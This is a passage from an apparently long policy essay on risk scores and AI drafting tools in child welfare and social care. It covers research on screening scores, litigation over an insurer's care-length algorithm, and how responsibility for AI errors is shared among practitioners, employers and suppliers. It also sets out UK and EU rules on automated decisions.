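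*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of such meetings in nearby Douglas County. The meetings covered 207 reports, some of them with a score available. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the tool put too much weight on history and lacked context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. This is compatible with the Larimer result if a score mainly affects what people discuss, but it also suggests that a county can buy such a tool and see very little change.

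Scores may have more effect later in a case. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) ran a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a score alongside the usual records when deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. Foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened. The placements themselves may explain some of the fall in reports, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents callers were worried about.

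Eiermann's *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (2024) found that, across 121 counties in eight states, adopting risk-scoring tools reduced confirmed findings of maltreatment by only about 1%. The effects depend on who sees the score and what they may do with it.

### The dispute over prediction

Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein argue that critics should compare the tools with the screening that came before them. Allegheny's screeners had hundreds of facts about each family and no practical way to weigh them during a call. According to the county, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that, before the county adopted the tool, screeners were 6 percentage points more likely to investigate reports about Black children than reports about white children with the same score. Afterwards,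 the size of this racial gap varied less between screeners.

The county's figure on earlier mistakes is partly circular because it uses the tool's own score to decide which cases were high-risk. A screener who closed a case with a score of 19 may have heard something on the phone that made the family's history irrelevant. The developers have better evidence in hospital records from Larimer, where children with higher scores later had more harm-related visits, so the score predicts more than the agency's own behaviour.

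Critics such as Joanna Redden and Shion Guha object to the data, the choice of outcome and the effect on families. Public records contain more information about people who use public services. For example, a mother's treatment for depression at a county clinic leaves a record that a tool can use, but treatment by a private therapist she pays herself does not. If a mother has more facts against her only because she is poor, her score may be too high.

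The choice of which outcome to predict can also build past bias into a model. A model that predicts removals learns from earlier decisions to remove children. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan in which calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. A model trained on such decisions could treat that difference as risk, even without race among its inputs. The Larimer tool excluded race, but most of its predictive power came from a family's previous contact with child protection, which may reflect unequal treatment.

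Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, argue that the child welfare system itself puts families at risk through heavy surveillance and arbitrary decisions. They find it ironic that Allegheny bought a tool to reduce screeners' bias, then relied on screeners to reduce the tool's bias. Stapleton and other researchers held discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, social workers and lawyers. They heard that the tools made the system feel more punitive and that the money would do more good if it went directly to families. The county's 2024 review reports these views but says the concerns do not appear justified. That response addresses the claim that scores widen racial gaps, on which the county has evidence, but not the parents' point about money, which is about what a child welfare agency should do.

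In the trials, giving a score to trained workers who remain free to ignore it has not widened racial gaps where researchers have looked, and it may have prevented some injuries. The evidence favours the developers on this question, but it does not support letting the score make the decision. It also does not settle the objection about families, because Grimon and Mills counted hospital visits and did not ask parents how an investigation had affected them.

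### How advice becomes a rule

Workers can be formally free to ignore a score and still find it hard to do so. When Allegheny's tool labelled an investigation "mandatory", only screeners who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval. In Stapleton and colleagues' corrected data, the label applied to 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children in discretionary reports. Screeners who opposed an investigation were therefore more likely to need approval when the family was Black.

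The screener also risks more by closing a case labelled high-risk than by sending an investigator to a family that didn't need one. If she closes the case and the child is later hurt, the file shows that she went against the label. An unnecessary investigation mostly burdens the family, and few people will ask her why she ordered it. According to the county's review, some screeners told researchers that they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. They also knew little about how the tool produced its scores, and some reran it with slightly different details to find out.

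Staff still overrode the mandatory label quite often. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' data, about a third of the cases labelled mandatory did not lead to an investigation, which is good evidence that the label had not become a rule, at least in the first 17 months. To check whether this is still true, an agency could count overrides each year, separately for new and experienced staff, and look at what happened to the children afterwards.

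Management targets can remove this freedom without changing the software. For example, nH Predict estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth, a large American health insurer, acquired the tool when it bought the company naviHealth in 2020. The news organisation STAT reported that internal documents showed managers setting staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts.

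For a patient with a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, a nurse who thought a woman needed three more days to learn to climb her stairs would miss it by a wide margin. If it applied to the average across many patients, the nurse could keep this woman longer but would have to shorten someone else's stay. Either way, her employer would judge her by how closely she matched the prediction, whatever its policy on clinical judgement.

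In 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued, alleging that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used the tool to deny cover in breach of the patients' insurance agreements, and that the tool overrode their doctors' decisions. The company denies this. A spokesperson told Becker's that the tool is a guide to what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow the government's criteria and the terms of the plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

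No court has decided which side is right. The judge let the case continue, and in March 2026 a magistrate judge ruled on which documents the company must hand over. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes the claims as allegations. According to Becker's, it granted the families' requests in full or in part in six of seven categories.

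The latest filing, from 17 August 2026, concerns a defence the company wants to add about the premiums its customers paid. In their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the families object that the company could have raised this defence months earlier. At that point the families had yet to submit their expert evidence on whether they can sue on behalf of other patients. An October 2025 scheduling order allowed work with trial experts to run until April 2027, so a verdict is probably a long way off. The internal documents matter most here because they could show what happened to staff who exceeded the projected number of days.

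### Assistants that answer practice questions

UK councils have mostly bought AI for drafting, and some exclude even the drafts from mental capacity and safeguarding decisions. But councils have also begun to use language models that suggest what to do.

Peterborough City Council's chatbot, Hey Geraldine, is named after Geraldine Jinks, a therapy practitioner who has worked for the council for 35 years. Her colleagues' many questions put pressure on her time, according to the BBC's *Council turns experienced worker into AI chatbot*. She helped the council turn her knowledge into a tool that answers in her usual style. It advises staff on equipment that helps people live at home, and draws on more than 500 pages of information, according to ADASS, the association of directors of adult social services.

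The council's leader, Dennis Jones, gives the example of a worker who asks the chatbot what is available to help someone who forgets to turn the oven off. Its suggestions include a locking valve for the cooker and a check by the fire service. Jones says the chatbot saves time and, along with other measures, helps people regain independence, but he gives no figures.

This is a fairly safe use, because the worker knows the person, the suggestions are ordinary, and she can reject any of them. The greater risk is in what she asked. If the man started forgetting the oven only last week, he may have an infection, and he needs to see a doctor before anyone fits a valve. An experienced colleague might ask when the forgetting began, and a chatbot could too, but a worker who wants a list of equipment may get a good one and stop there. The council also has to keep those 500 pages up to date, including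 after Jinks retires.

Other assistants come closer to the central decisions of social work. Wigan Council and the company Agilisys have developed a set of AI tools for adult social care that offers staff instant support and automates needs assessments, according to the Local Government Association's *Wigan Council*. Unlike a suggestion about a cooker valve, which informs the practitioner's judgement, a suggested answer to whether someone can wash safely without help may be the judgement itself.

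A suggestion with reasons is easier to check than a score alone. A worker can see that an assistant is wrong to recommend a gas valve for a man with an electric cooker, but if a tool gives a family a score of 17, she can only compare the number with her own impression of them. Reasons also make it easier to explain a decision to the person it affects, provided the reasons are true and the worker agrees with them.

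Explanations can also persuade people when the advice is wrong. In the experiment with 46 physicians described earlier, doctors resisted wrong AI advice far less often when it came with a citation. A language model can write convincing reasons for a bad suggestion as easily as for a good one, and those reasons may not describe how it arrived at the suggestion. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that showing Allegheny screeners the facts behind a score might have helped them notice the false zeros, or might have led them to trust the summary and stop looking at the original records.

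Bare scores have two advantages. An agency can test them by counting how many children with a score of 20 a court later removed. To test a paragraph of advice in the same way, it would first have to decide what counts as a good result. Workers in Colorado also knew that their score left out the new allegation, so they had a clear reason to set it aside when they heard something different on the call. A practitioner has no such obvious reason to trust her own view over the answer of an AI assistant that has processed the case notes, the history and the latest report.

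The Larimer teams read the whole allegation aloud before anyone opened the risk score. Similarly, a practitioner using an AI assistant, for example to draft a case note, can write down her own view before reading its output. If she then changes her mind, the record will show which fact or argument changed it.

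## How responsibility is divided between practitioner, employer and supplier

A practitioner can form her own view before she reads the AI's draft, but she probably didn't choose the software and may have no say in how much time she has to check its output. Professional bodies mostly tell her what she must answer for, and governments have begun to set out what care organisations must do, but both pay much less attention to suppliers.

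### What professional bodies tell practitioners

In March 2025 the British Association of Social Workers (BASW), a membership body, published *Generative AI and Social Work*, which tells social workers that accountability for using AI output "ultimately sits with you". BASW also expects employers to train staff before expecting them to use a tool, give clear guidance, appoint a senior practice lead and keep evaluating the tool. But it adds that accountability "nevertheless" stays with the social worker, so social workers apparently still answer for the output even if their employer never trained them.

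All this comes under the heading "Who is liable for any errors?", although most of the answer is about accountability. A social worker could read it and still not know whether she or her council would have to pay compensation.

Social Work England, the regulator, requires social workers to be accountable for their practice, and Islington Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* applies this requirement to AI. But the regulator's own research, *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work*, found that in practice it is not always clear whether the social worker, the line manager or the software's makers are accountable for the software's output. Many participants thought that social workers should be responsible for the accuracy of their records.

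Social Work England's *Exploring AI in social work practice* (2026) describes a May 2026 discussion between the regulator and sector leaders about whether detailed rules would undercut the idea that each social worker answers for how she uses AI. Presumably the worry is that someone who followed the rules could blame the rules. This is a weak reason to withhold guidance. Doctors have prescribing guidelines and still answer for their prescriptions, and it is fairer to discipline a social worker for a poor check if she knew beforehand what a good one involved. Participants also worried that detailed rules would soon be out of date, which is a better argument for keeping to broad principles.

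In the United States, the National Association of Social Workers (NASW) is a membership body, and state boards license practitioners. Galvan (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence*, an NASW guide for clinical social workers, that they "must take responsibility for their own AI literacy" while no national framework exists. NASW's *AI and Social Work* tells them to vet vendors and minimise the identifying details they enter. An NASW working group has also recommended extra guidance on applying the association's Code of Ethics to AI.

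The Ontario College of Social Workers and Social Service Workers, a regulator, places the most responsibility on the individual. It says in its *Practice Notes* (October 2026) that identifying and addressing the risks of any technology is the registrant's "sole responsibility". The college does not recommend particular tools or give technology advice. Its position makes sense for a therapist in private practice, who buys her own software and can cancel the subscription if it makes mistakes, but a hospital social worker usually can't choose or cancel the software she uses.

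Most American social workers seem closer to the hospital social worker's position. The University of Texas at Austin School of Social Work reported preliminary results from a survey of 860 NASW members, of whom 63% used AI in their work. Only 24% considered themselves key decision-makers in their organisation's adoption of it, and 30% said their department had no plan for adopting it. NASW's *National Survey Finds Most Social Workers Already Using Artificial Intelligence*, which reports the full survey, adds that some practitioners may not know which of their systems contain AI, which would make it hard for them to vet the suppliers.

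Nurses in Ontario have clearer instructions. Under a documentation standard in force since February 2026, they are accountable for everything they enter in a health record, including text that AI helped to write. The College of Nurses of Ontario's *Can Nurses Use Artificial Intelligence Tools to Document Client Care?* tells them to verify that the text is accurate, complete and appropriate, and that it reflects their own assessment and judgement. Checking that it is complete includes looking for omissions. Nurses must also use tools that their employer has approved, so the employer must decide whether to approve a tool before nurses start using it. The UK's nursing regulator does not yet have anything this specific in its Code. The NMC's *Initial feedback on the Code calls for greater focus on AI* reports that nurses want the revised version to account for AI, and gives September 2026 as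 the planned date for a consultation.

All these bodies hold the practitioner responsible for the note. They disagree much more about what her employer must do first.

### What governments ask of organisations

Two government departments jointly published the English guidance of 20 November 2026. The Department for Education says the guidance is mainly for councils, but its principles also apply to other organisations providing social care, such as care homes. Practitioners have a separate quick guide, and the departments expect to add more resources later.

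The guidance covers governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. In the Department of Health and Social Care's announcement, Isabelle Trowler, chief social worker at the Department for Education, said organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use". Her statement is a clearer demand on employers than BASW's list of what they should do. But the guidance is non-statutory, so a council does not break the law merely by ignoring it.

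*Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace, 2026) was sent to the heads of Scottish NHS boards, councils and health and social care partnerships on 17 August. It encourages every organisation to have an AI oversight group with people from several disciplines. An existing committee can serve as this group if staff know who has the responsibility and the expertise. Under the guidance, organisations should document risks and keep reassessing them from the first plans until they retire the tool. They should also involve trade unions as early as possible.

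McLaughlin and colleagues hold the organisation responsible for lawful, secure and professionally accountable use of AI scribes, whichever supplier it buys from. They also summarise principles from the Scottish Social Services Council, the country's care regulator, under which the person using AI remains accountable for the quality and accuracy of the work. The two positions are compatible if the organisation is accountable for the decision to use a scribe and the worker for the note. They leave open who is accountable when the note is wrong because the organisation chose an unsuitable scribe or gave the worker no time to check the note.

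The Scottish officials mention supplier liability in one sentence, where they tell organisations to consider their contractual arrangements fully. A contract can decide whether the council or the supplier bears the cost of an error, but it can't settle what either owes the family, because the family didn't sign it.

The Oxford collaboration on generative AI in adult social care, whose members include care organisations such as Scottish Care, has also tried to set common rules. Its 2024 statement said AI should support human rights, independence, choice and control, dignity, equality and wellbeing. The collaboration has since published ethical principles and guidance on responsible use. McLaughlin and colleagues summarise its message as augmenting human-centred care rather than replacing relationships, empathy and professional judgement. A care home could use these values to reject a tool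 that leaves residents with less choice, but it would need a more detailed division of duties to determine who should have caught a false sentence in a record.

Managers may not have received much of this advice yet. In October, Lepone (2026) reported in *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds* that a charity was calling for more support for care providers. *UB study looks at the current state of ethically balancing AI* (University at Buffalo, 2026) describes a survey of 103 social workers with advanced degrees in the United States, the vast majority of whom said their employer gave little guidance and had few AI policies.

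### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the problem is more fundamental than poor guidance. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine learns, it may not be fair to hold anyone responsible for what it does.

Matthias starts from the common view that a person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which means knowing how it is likely to behave and being able to act differently. The maker of an ordinary machine has this control because its engineers decide how the machine works. If the operator ignores the manual, responsibility passes to her. But a learning machine gets much of its behaviour from data and experience, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict everything it will do. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept that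 no one is responsible for some of the harm they do.

An invented sentence in a case note seems to fit this description. No engineer instructed the tool to mention suicidal thoughts, the social worker didn't ask it to, and her council had no way to know that it would do so in this note.

One reply to Matthias's argument is that people can be responsible for a risk without being able to predict the particular accident. A driver who never has his brakes serviced can't know where they will fail, but he is to blame when they do. Suppliers and councils now know that language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, so they can take precautions without knowing where the next one will appear. Matthias's argument is stronger when a tool fails in a way that nobody had reason to expect.

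Deborah Johnson takes the reply further in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015). She argues that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on how people choose to design and use the technology and whom they hold responsible for it, rather than on the technology's complexity. For instance, a council could refuse to switch on a tool until a named person had accepted responsibility for testing it.

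*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) splits the problem into four parts. AI can make it harder to find someone who deserves blame, harder for people to explain their actions to one another, and harder for public bodies to explain themselves to citizens. It can also weaken people's sense that preventing harm is their job. These problems need different remedies. Suppose a supplier tested its tool well, the council trained its staff and gave them time, and a social worker compared the draft with the transcript but missed one line. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the council can still explain to the family what happened, correct the record and look for the same error elsewhere. In care work, then, the part of Matthias's gap that remains is mainly the difficulty of finding someone to blame, which is much less serious than having nobody who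 must answer for the error.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can end up with far too much of the blame when something goes wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the person nearest the failure absorbs the blame, despite having had little control, and this protects the reputations of the technology and the company behind it.

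One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, but the valve had stuck open. The operators thought the light meant that the valve was closed, and they later received much of the blame. An approved AI draft can mislead a manager in a similar way. The approval shows that a social worker clicked "approve", but the manager may think it means that she checked every sentence.

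Social workers who assume full responsibility for AI transcription tools could easily become a crumple zone. Eichler (2026) reported that senior researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute had warned of this, saying that social workers may carry disproportionate risk for errors in AI-generated content.

But sometimes the nearest person did have control. If a trained social worker with half an hour to spare pastes in a draft without reading it, she deserves much of the blame. Elish's idea applies to people whose control was limited, so someone has to find out how much control a practitioner had before using it to excuse her.

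Holding practitioners accountable can also make them check more carefully. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with a simulated flight task in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors than other participants. The task was very different from social work, but the result gives councils a reason to hold staff accountable for accuracy as well as the number of notes they finish, though not to hold staff alone accountable.

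### Following one false sentence

Suppose a social worker visits a mother who talks about money and her son's poor sleep. The AI's draft note of the visit includes the sentence "She disclosed suicidal thoughts but has no current plan", which nothing in the conversation supports. The social worker has five minutes to review the draft and approves it. Her manager reads the note before a child protection meeting and recommends closer monitoring of the family. The mother first sees the sentence in the papers for the meeting.

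To divide the responsibility, it helps to ask who could have prevented the error and who could have known about it.

The social worker could have noticed the false sentence, because she was in the room, and deleting it would have taken seconds. She also had an unusually good clue. If the mother had disclosed suicidal thoughts, the social worker would have asked about them at once and probably arranged help before she left, and she remembers doing neither. A wrong date gives no such clue, so it is fairer to expect her to notice this sentence than most other errors. She is less responsible if she wrote up five visits that evening or if nobody had told her that the tool makes things up.

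Her manager wasn't there and could not tell from the sentence that it was false. But the note recorded suicidal thoughts and no response to them, so the manager should have phoned the social worker. Managers also control much of the workload. If this one knew her team had five minutes for each draft, she had reason to expect errors to get through. NASW's Code of Ethics requires supervisors to have the knowledge and skill to supervise appropriately, according to NASW's *Social Workers' Ethical Responsibilities in Practice Settings*. For a manager whose staff use AI drafts, that ought to include knowing how the drafts go wrong.

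The council could have known roughly how often the tool produces sentences like this one, though not that it would produce this one. It could have tested the tool on its own staff's conversations beforehand. It also chose the product, decided staff could use it in child protection and set the caseloads. CELCIS's *AI Glossary for Childrens Social Care* tells councils they must understand who built a tool before using it, especially for safeguarding decisions.

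The supplier controls the instructions to the language model and the layout of the form. If the form has a heading for mental health, the model may be more likely to write something under it even when the subject never came up. The supplier could test for this and instruct the model to leave the section blank in that case. If another company trained the model, the supplier depends on that company for some fixes, but it still decides which model to put into a product for social workers.

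Suppliers can also learn about rare errors much sooner than anyone else. If a tool invented a statement about suicide once in every 2,000 notes, a social worker who writes ten notes a week would see one about every four years. A council with 300 social workers would have three every two weeks, and a supplier with 50 councils of that size would have 75 a week. The supplier could therefore recognise a pattern when the first social worker to see the error might reasonably think it was a one-off.

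The supplier only sees this pattern if people report the errors. A social worker who deletes the sentence without reporting it protects one family, but her manager, the council and the supplier don't learn about the error. The Scottish regulator SSSC's *Five key principles for the responsible use of AI* (2026) usefully tells care staff to report inaccuracies to their manager straight away. The manager then has to pass the report on, and the supplier has to warn its other customers.

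The table lists the resulting duties. The duties of the practitioner and the care organisation overlap a good deal with existing guidance. The professional bodies have written little about suppliers, so the supplier's duties are based mainly on what it controls and can know.

| | Controls | Can know | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner | Whether the draft enters the record | What the person said and did | Check the draft, confirm serious statements against the recording, report errors, say when there is no time to check |
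| Manager | Workload and supervision | Which notes don't add up, and who is short of time | Make time for checking, question odd entries, pass on reports |
| Care organisation | Choice of tool, permitted uses, training and staffing | How often the tool fails in its own records | Test the tool, train staff, name the person in charge, explain errors to the people they affect |
| Supplier | The product's design, instructions and updates | Errors across all its customers | Publish test results, fix known faults, warn every customer, announce changes to the model |

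Most of the blame can shift from one party to another depending on the facts of the case. If another council had reported the same fabrication in March and the supplier told nobody, the supplier bears most of the blame for a similar error in June. If the supplier sent a warning and the council did nothing with it, the council bears most of the blame. If the council passed the warning to staff and gave them time to act on it, a social worker who still approved the sentence without reading it has little excuse.

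### Whether sharing responsibility lets everyone off

A family may see this division of duties as an excuse. The social worker can blame her caseload, the manager the budget, the council the supplier, and the supplier can cite a contract clause that requires users to check all output. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to identify anyone who is responsible for the result.

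Adding people does not necessarily catch more errors. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues compared people working alone on a flight task with crews of two. The crews were just as likely to miss problems that the automation failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions. A social worker who expects her manager to catch mistakes may check less carefully, while the manager assumes that a note she has approved is sound.

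Sharing responsibility among more people does not reduce how much each of them bears. A social worker can be fully responsible for approving a sentence she didn't read, and the council fully responsible for giving her only five minutes to read it. The many-hands problem arises when people share one vague duty, such as "ensuring human oversight". It is easier to avoid when each duty belongs to a named person who accepted it before the tool went live. A council can check for the problem by asking its managers who decided that the tool was accurate enough for child protection. If three managers each name another, the council has the problem.

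The family also needs one place to take its complaint. A mother wrongly recorded as suicidal should not have to work out whether the fault lay in the microphone, the language model or the form. Her complaint should go to the care organisation, which chose the tool and the supplier and employs the social worker. The organisation can dispute costs with the supplier afterwards.

The opposite objection is that the practitioner still carries too much responsibility. She is often untrained and overloaded, and her name is on the note. It is unfair to blame people for not doing what they could not do. On the assumptions used earlier, comparing a draft from an hour's visit with the whole transcript could take 38 minutes. A council that allows five minutes can't fairly discipline someone for skipping the comparison. The Ontario college's "sole responsibility" wording has the same weakness when it applies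 to staff who had no part in choosing the tool.

This objection has limits too. Poor training might explain why a social worker didn't know that AI drafts contain convincing but false details, but not why she signed a statement about suicide that she would have recognised as false if she had read it. Overload is a better excuse, especially if she has told her manager that she can't check the drafts properly, because the manager then knows about the risk and has more power than she does to reduce it.

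BASW says employers should not expect staff to use AI without training. This suggests a fairer rule than its statement about where accountability ultimately sits. A practitioner should still have to explain what she did, but her organisation should not blame her for an error that training, time and access to the recording would have helped her catch unless it can show that it gave her all three.

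### Unregistered staff and private chatbots

These arguments also apply to staff without a professional register, but those staff have less to rely on. In 2013, Skills for Care and Skills for Health published a voluntary code for care workers in England, which asks them to be able to answer for their actions and omissions. No regulator enforces it. In Scotland, where home carers are registered, the regulator has told them that "AI is not responsible for your actions and decisions, you are".

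A hypothetical home carer in England has a few minutes between visits and is writing her notes in her second language. She types "ate half her lunch, seemed muddled" into a free chatbot on her phone, then pastes its reply, "enjoyed her lunch and was in good spirits", into the record. The evening carer, who might have called a doctor about the confusion, sees nothing to worry about.

The carer could have noticed the change, and she should answer for it, but her agency controlled more of what led to it. The agency decided how much paid time she had for notes, whether she got any training and whether she had an approved tool to help with her English. Its carers have no professional body to ring for advice, which is a reason to expect more guidance from the agency than a council owes an experienced social worker. No regulator will look into the carer's conduct, so the agency's own inquiry may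 be the only one, and the agency has an interest in finding her at fault.

Registered staff also use chatbots privately. A child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, used ChatGPT to help draft a court report. In the survey for Social Work England's 2025 research, 40% of 155 social workers had used AI with direction from their employer, and 24% had used generative AI without such direction. Some employers may have had no rules on AI, so the 24% figure does not measure rule-breaking. But social workers in the study's focus groups knew of cases in which people had entered personal information into publicly available chatbots.

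BASW warns that a social worker's liability increases if something goes wrong after she uses AI on a private device, or on a work device without specific permission. The argument from control supports this, because she chose the tool herself and her employer had no chance to test it, restrict its use or train her. She may also have done harm even if the AI's summary is accurate, because to get it she gave a family's details to a company with which the council has no agreement.

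An employer can nevertheless foresee private use. Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias* quotes Luke Geoghegan of BASW, who expected social workers to come across AI when searching online for resources, whether or not their employer had introduced it. A council that bans chatbots, offers no alternative and raises caseloads has good reason to expect that some staff will use them at home. It would learn more by asking staff what they use, and promising not to punish honest answers, than by repeating the ban.

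The supplier's obligations also depend on whether the council bought the tool. A council that buys a transcription tool can require error reports, data deletion and notice of model changes in the contract. When a social worker uses a free chatbot, the only agreement is the one she accepted when she opened her account. If the mother later asks where the sentence about suicide came from, the council may have to ask the social worker to check the chat history on her own phone.

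## What the law requires of human involvement

In the UK and the EU, people have extra rights when software alone makes an important decision about them. If a council's software makes such a decision about a family and a social worker only clicks "approve", the family could lose those rights, depending on whether courts and regulators count the click as human involvement.

### When a decision counts as automated

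Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as the loss of home care. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's highest court, the CJEU. It concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which facts it had used or how much each one counted. It said its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

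The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. Had the court ruled otherwise, nobody would have had to explain the score to the loan applicant, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling depended on the German court's factual finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low (Verfassungsblog, 2023). An organisation therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by calling a score advisory, because the court looks at what people do with it. The ruling sets no threshold for how often staff must depart from a score before the decision counts as their own.

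UK courts can take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it, because it came after Brexit. According to Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, the UK also has its own test, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can specify in regulations which cases qualify.

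Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the reform as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards. The change is smaller in care work because almost every decision about someone's care uses health data. The Act still prohibits solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, unless the person explicitly consents or there is both a substantial public interest and a basis in law or contract. Where an automated decision is lawful, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them comment, contest it and ask for a human to step in.

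The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is draft guidance, published for consultation on 31 March, that will inform a statutory code of practice on AI. In hiring, where the same legal test applies, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. A nurse's involvement might fail this test if her manager expects her to stay within 1% of a predicted length of stay, even when she signs every decision herself. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

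The Act doesn't set a minimum time for a review. The most sensible reading of "meaningful" is that the reviewer must have enough time and information to reach a different answer. A social worker with five minutes and no access to the recording may not have enough of either.

### A note, an alert and a score

A case note usually records what happened and doesn't decide anything, so the rules on automated decisions don't cover it, even if nobody checks the draft. In the earlier example of the mother wrongly described as suicidal in the AI's note, the manager relied on a false sentence but made the decision herself. Most uses of AI transcription tools in care probably fall outside these rules for the same reason. The council still has a duty under data protection law to keep accurate records and be able to show that it does.

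Suppose, however, that an AI draft states that a man can wash without help, the social worker approves it without reading it, and the council uses it to set his hours of care. The council may then have made an automated decision. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that some staff use AI uncritically to complete parts of care plans. In Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), the solicitor James Arrowsmith raises the related concern that AI may then be helping to shape the fine detail of decisions.

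A sensor alert is even less likely to fall under the rules on automated decisions, because a night worker goes to the bedroom and decides what to do. Wiggin's *Automated decision making* explains that the ICO's draft gives "decision" a broad meaning, but the decision must also have a serious effect on the person. A missed fall certainly can have that effect, but the absence of an alert is hard to call a decision, and a human manager decided to stop the night checks. The rules would apply if software automatically cut a woman's night-time care based on months of sensor data.

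A child-protection score is the closest of these cases to SCHUFA. Allegheny County is outside these laws, but an English council that adopted the same tool would be covered. The score is clearly profiling, and an investigation probably affects a family seriously enough to meet the legal threshold. In the tool's first 17 months, Allegheny's staff, who had heard the original calls, did not investigate about a third of the cases it labelled mandatory. They departed from the score far more often than the banks in SCHUFA, which refused almost everyone with a low score, so their decisions were probably not automated.

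If staff later accepted 98% of the labels after a few seconds each, the same software could be making automated decisions. The high rate of agreement would not prove this on its own, because a good screener should often agree with a good score. The council would also need to know what staff looked at before they agreed and whether they noticed when the score was wrong. In the EU, the GDPR's introductory text adds that solely automated decisions of this kind should not concern a child.

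### Care tools under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, whether the strictest rules apply depends first on what a tool is for, so having a human in the loop makes less difference. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act can also apply to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU. A British supplier selling to an Irish care home therefore has to consider the Act, but an English council using the same tool in England does not.

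Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. The most important for care are tools that public authorities, or organisations acting for them, use to assess eligibility for essential services or to grant, reduce or withdraw those services. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) includes long-term care and childcare among these services. The table gives some of the draft's examples, which also appear on the Commission's *Essential Services* web page.

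| Tool | Position in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that shares out limited home-care hours | High-risk | It strongly influences who gets care |
| Chatbot that answers legal questions about one person's claim to care | High-risk | Its answers influence the official's decision |
| Chatbot that looks up facts for a healthcare claim, such as the person's age | Exempt | It does not evaluate the claim, and the official must review the facts |
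| Tool that transcribes and summarises a benefits interview | Exempt if the official was present and can check the summary | The summary supports the decision but does not determine it |
| Chatbot that judges how urgent a mental health crisis is | High-risk | It carries out emergency triage |

The exemption for summaries is the most relevant one for social workers. It requires the official to be able to check the summary, but the draft doesn't require evidence that officials find the errors. Clinicians in one experiment missed about half the omissions in AI summaries, so being able to check is a weak condition. The exemption would be much harder to justify for a tool that also suggested whether the person was eligible.

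Suppliers cannot avoid the high-risk rules just by telling customers to have a person check the output, because the Commission's draft treats human oversight as one of the requirements for high-risk tools. A person's role may help to show that a tool does only a narrow or preparatory task, which can qualify it for an exemption, but a tool that profiles people cannot be exempt.

The Act's list of high-risk uses does not name child-protection scores, and families don't apply for investigations as they would for a service. AEQUITAS's *Introduction and background*, part of an assessment of a system that flags children at risk, concludes that the system does not directly affect people in the areas the Act lists. By contrast, police tools that score the risk to victims of domestic violence are high-risk, and the European Commission says the exemption doesn't apply to them because they profile people.

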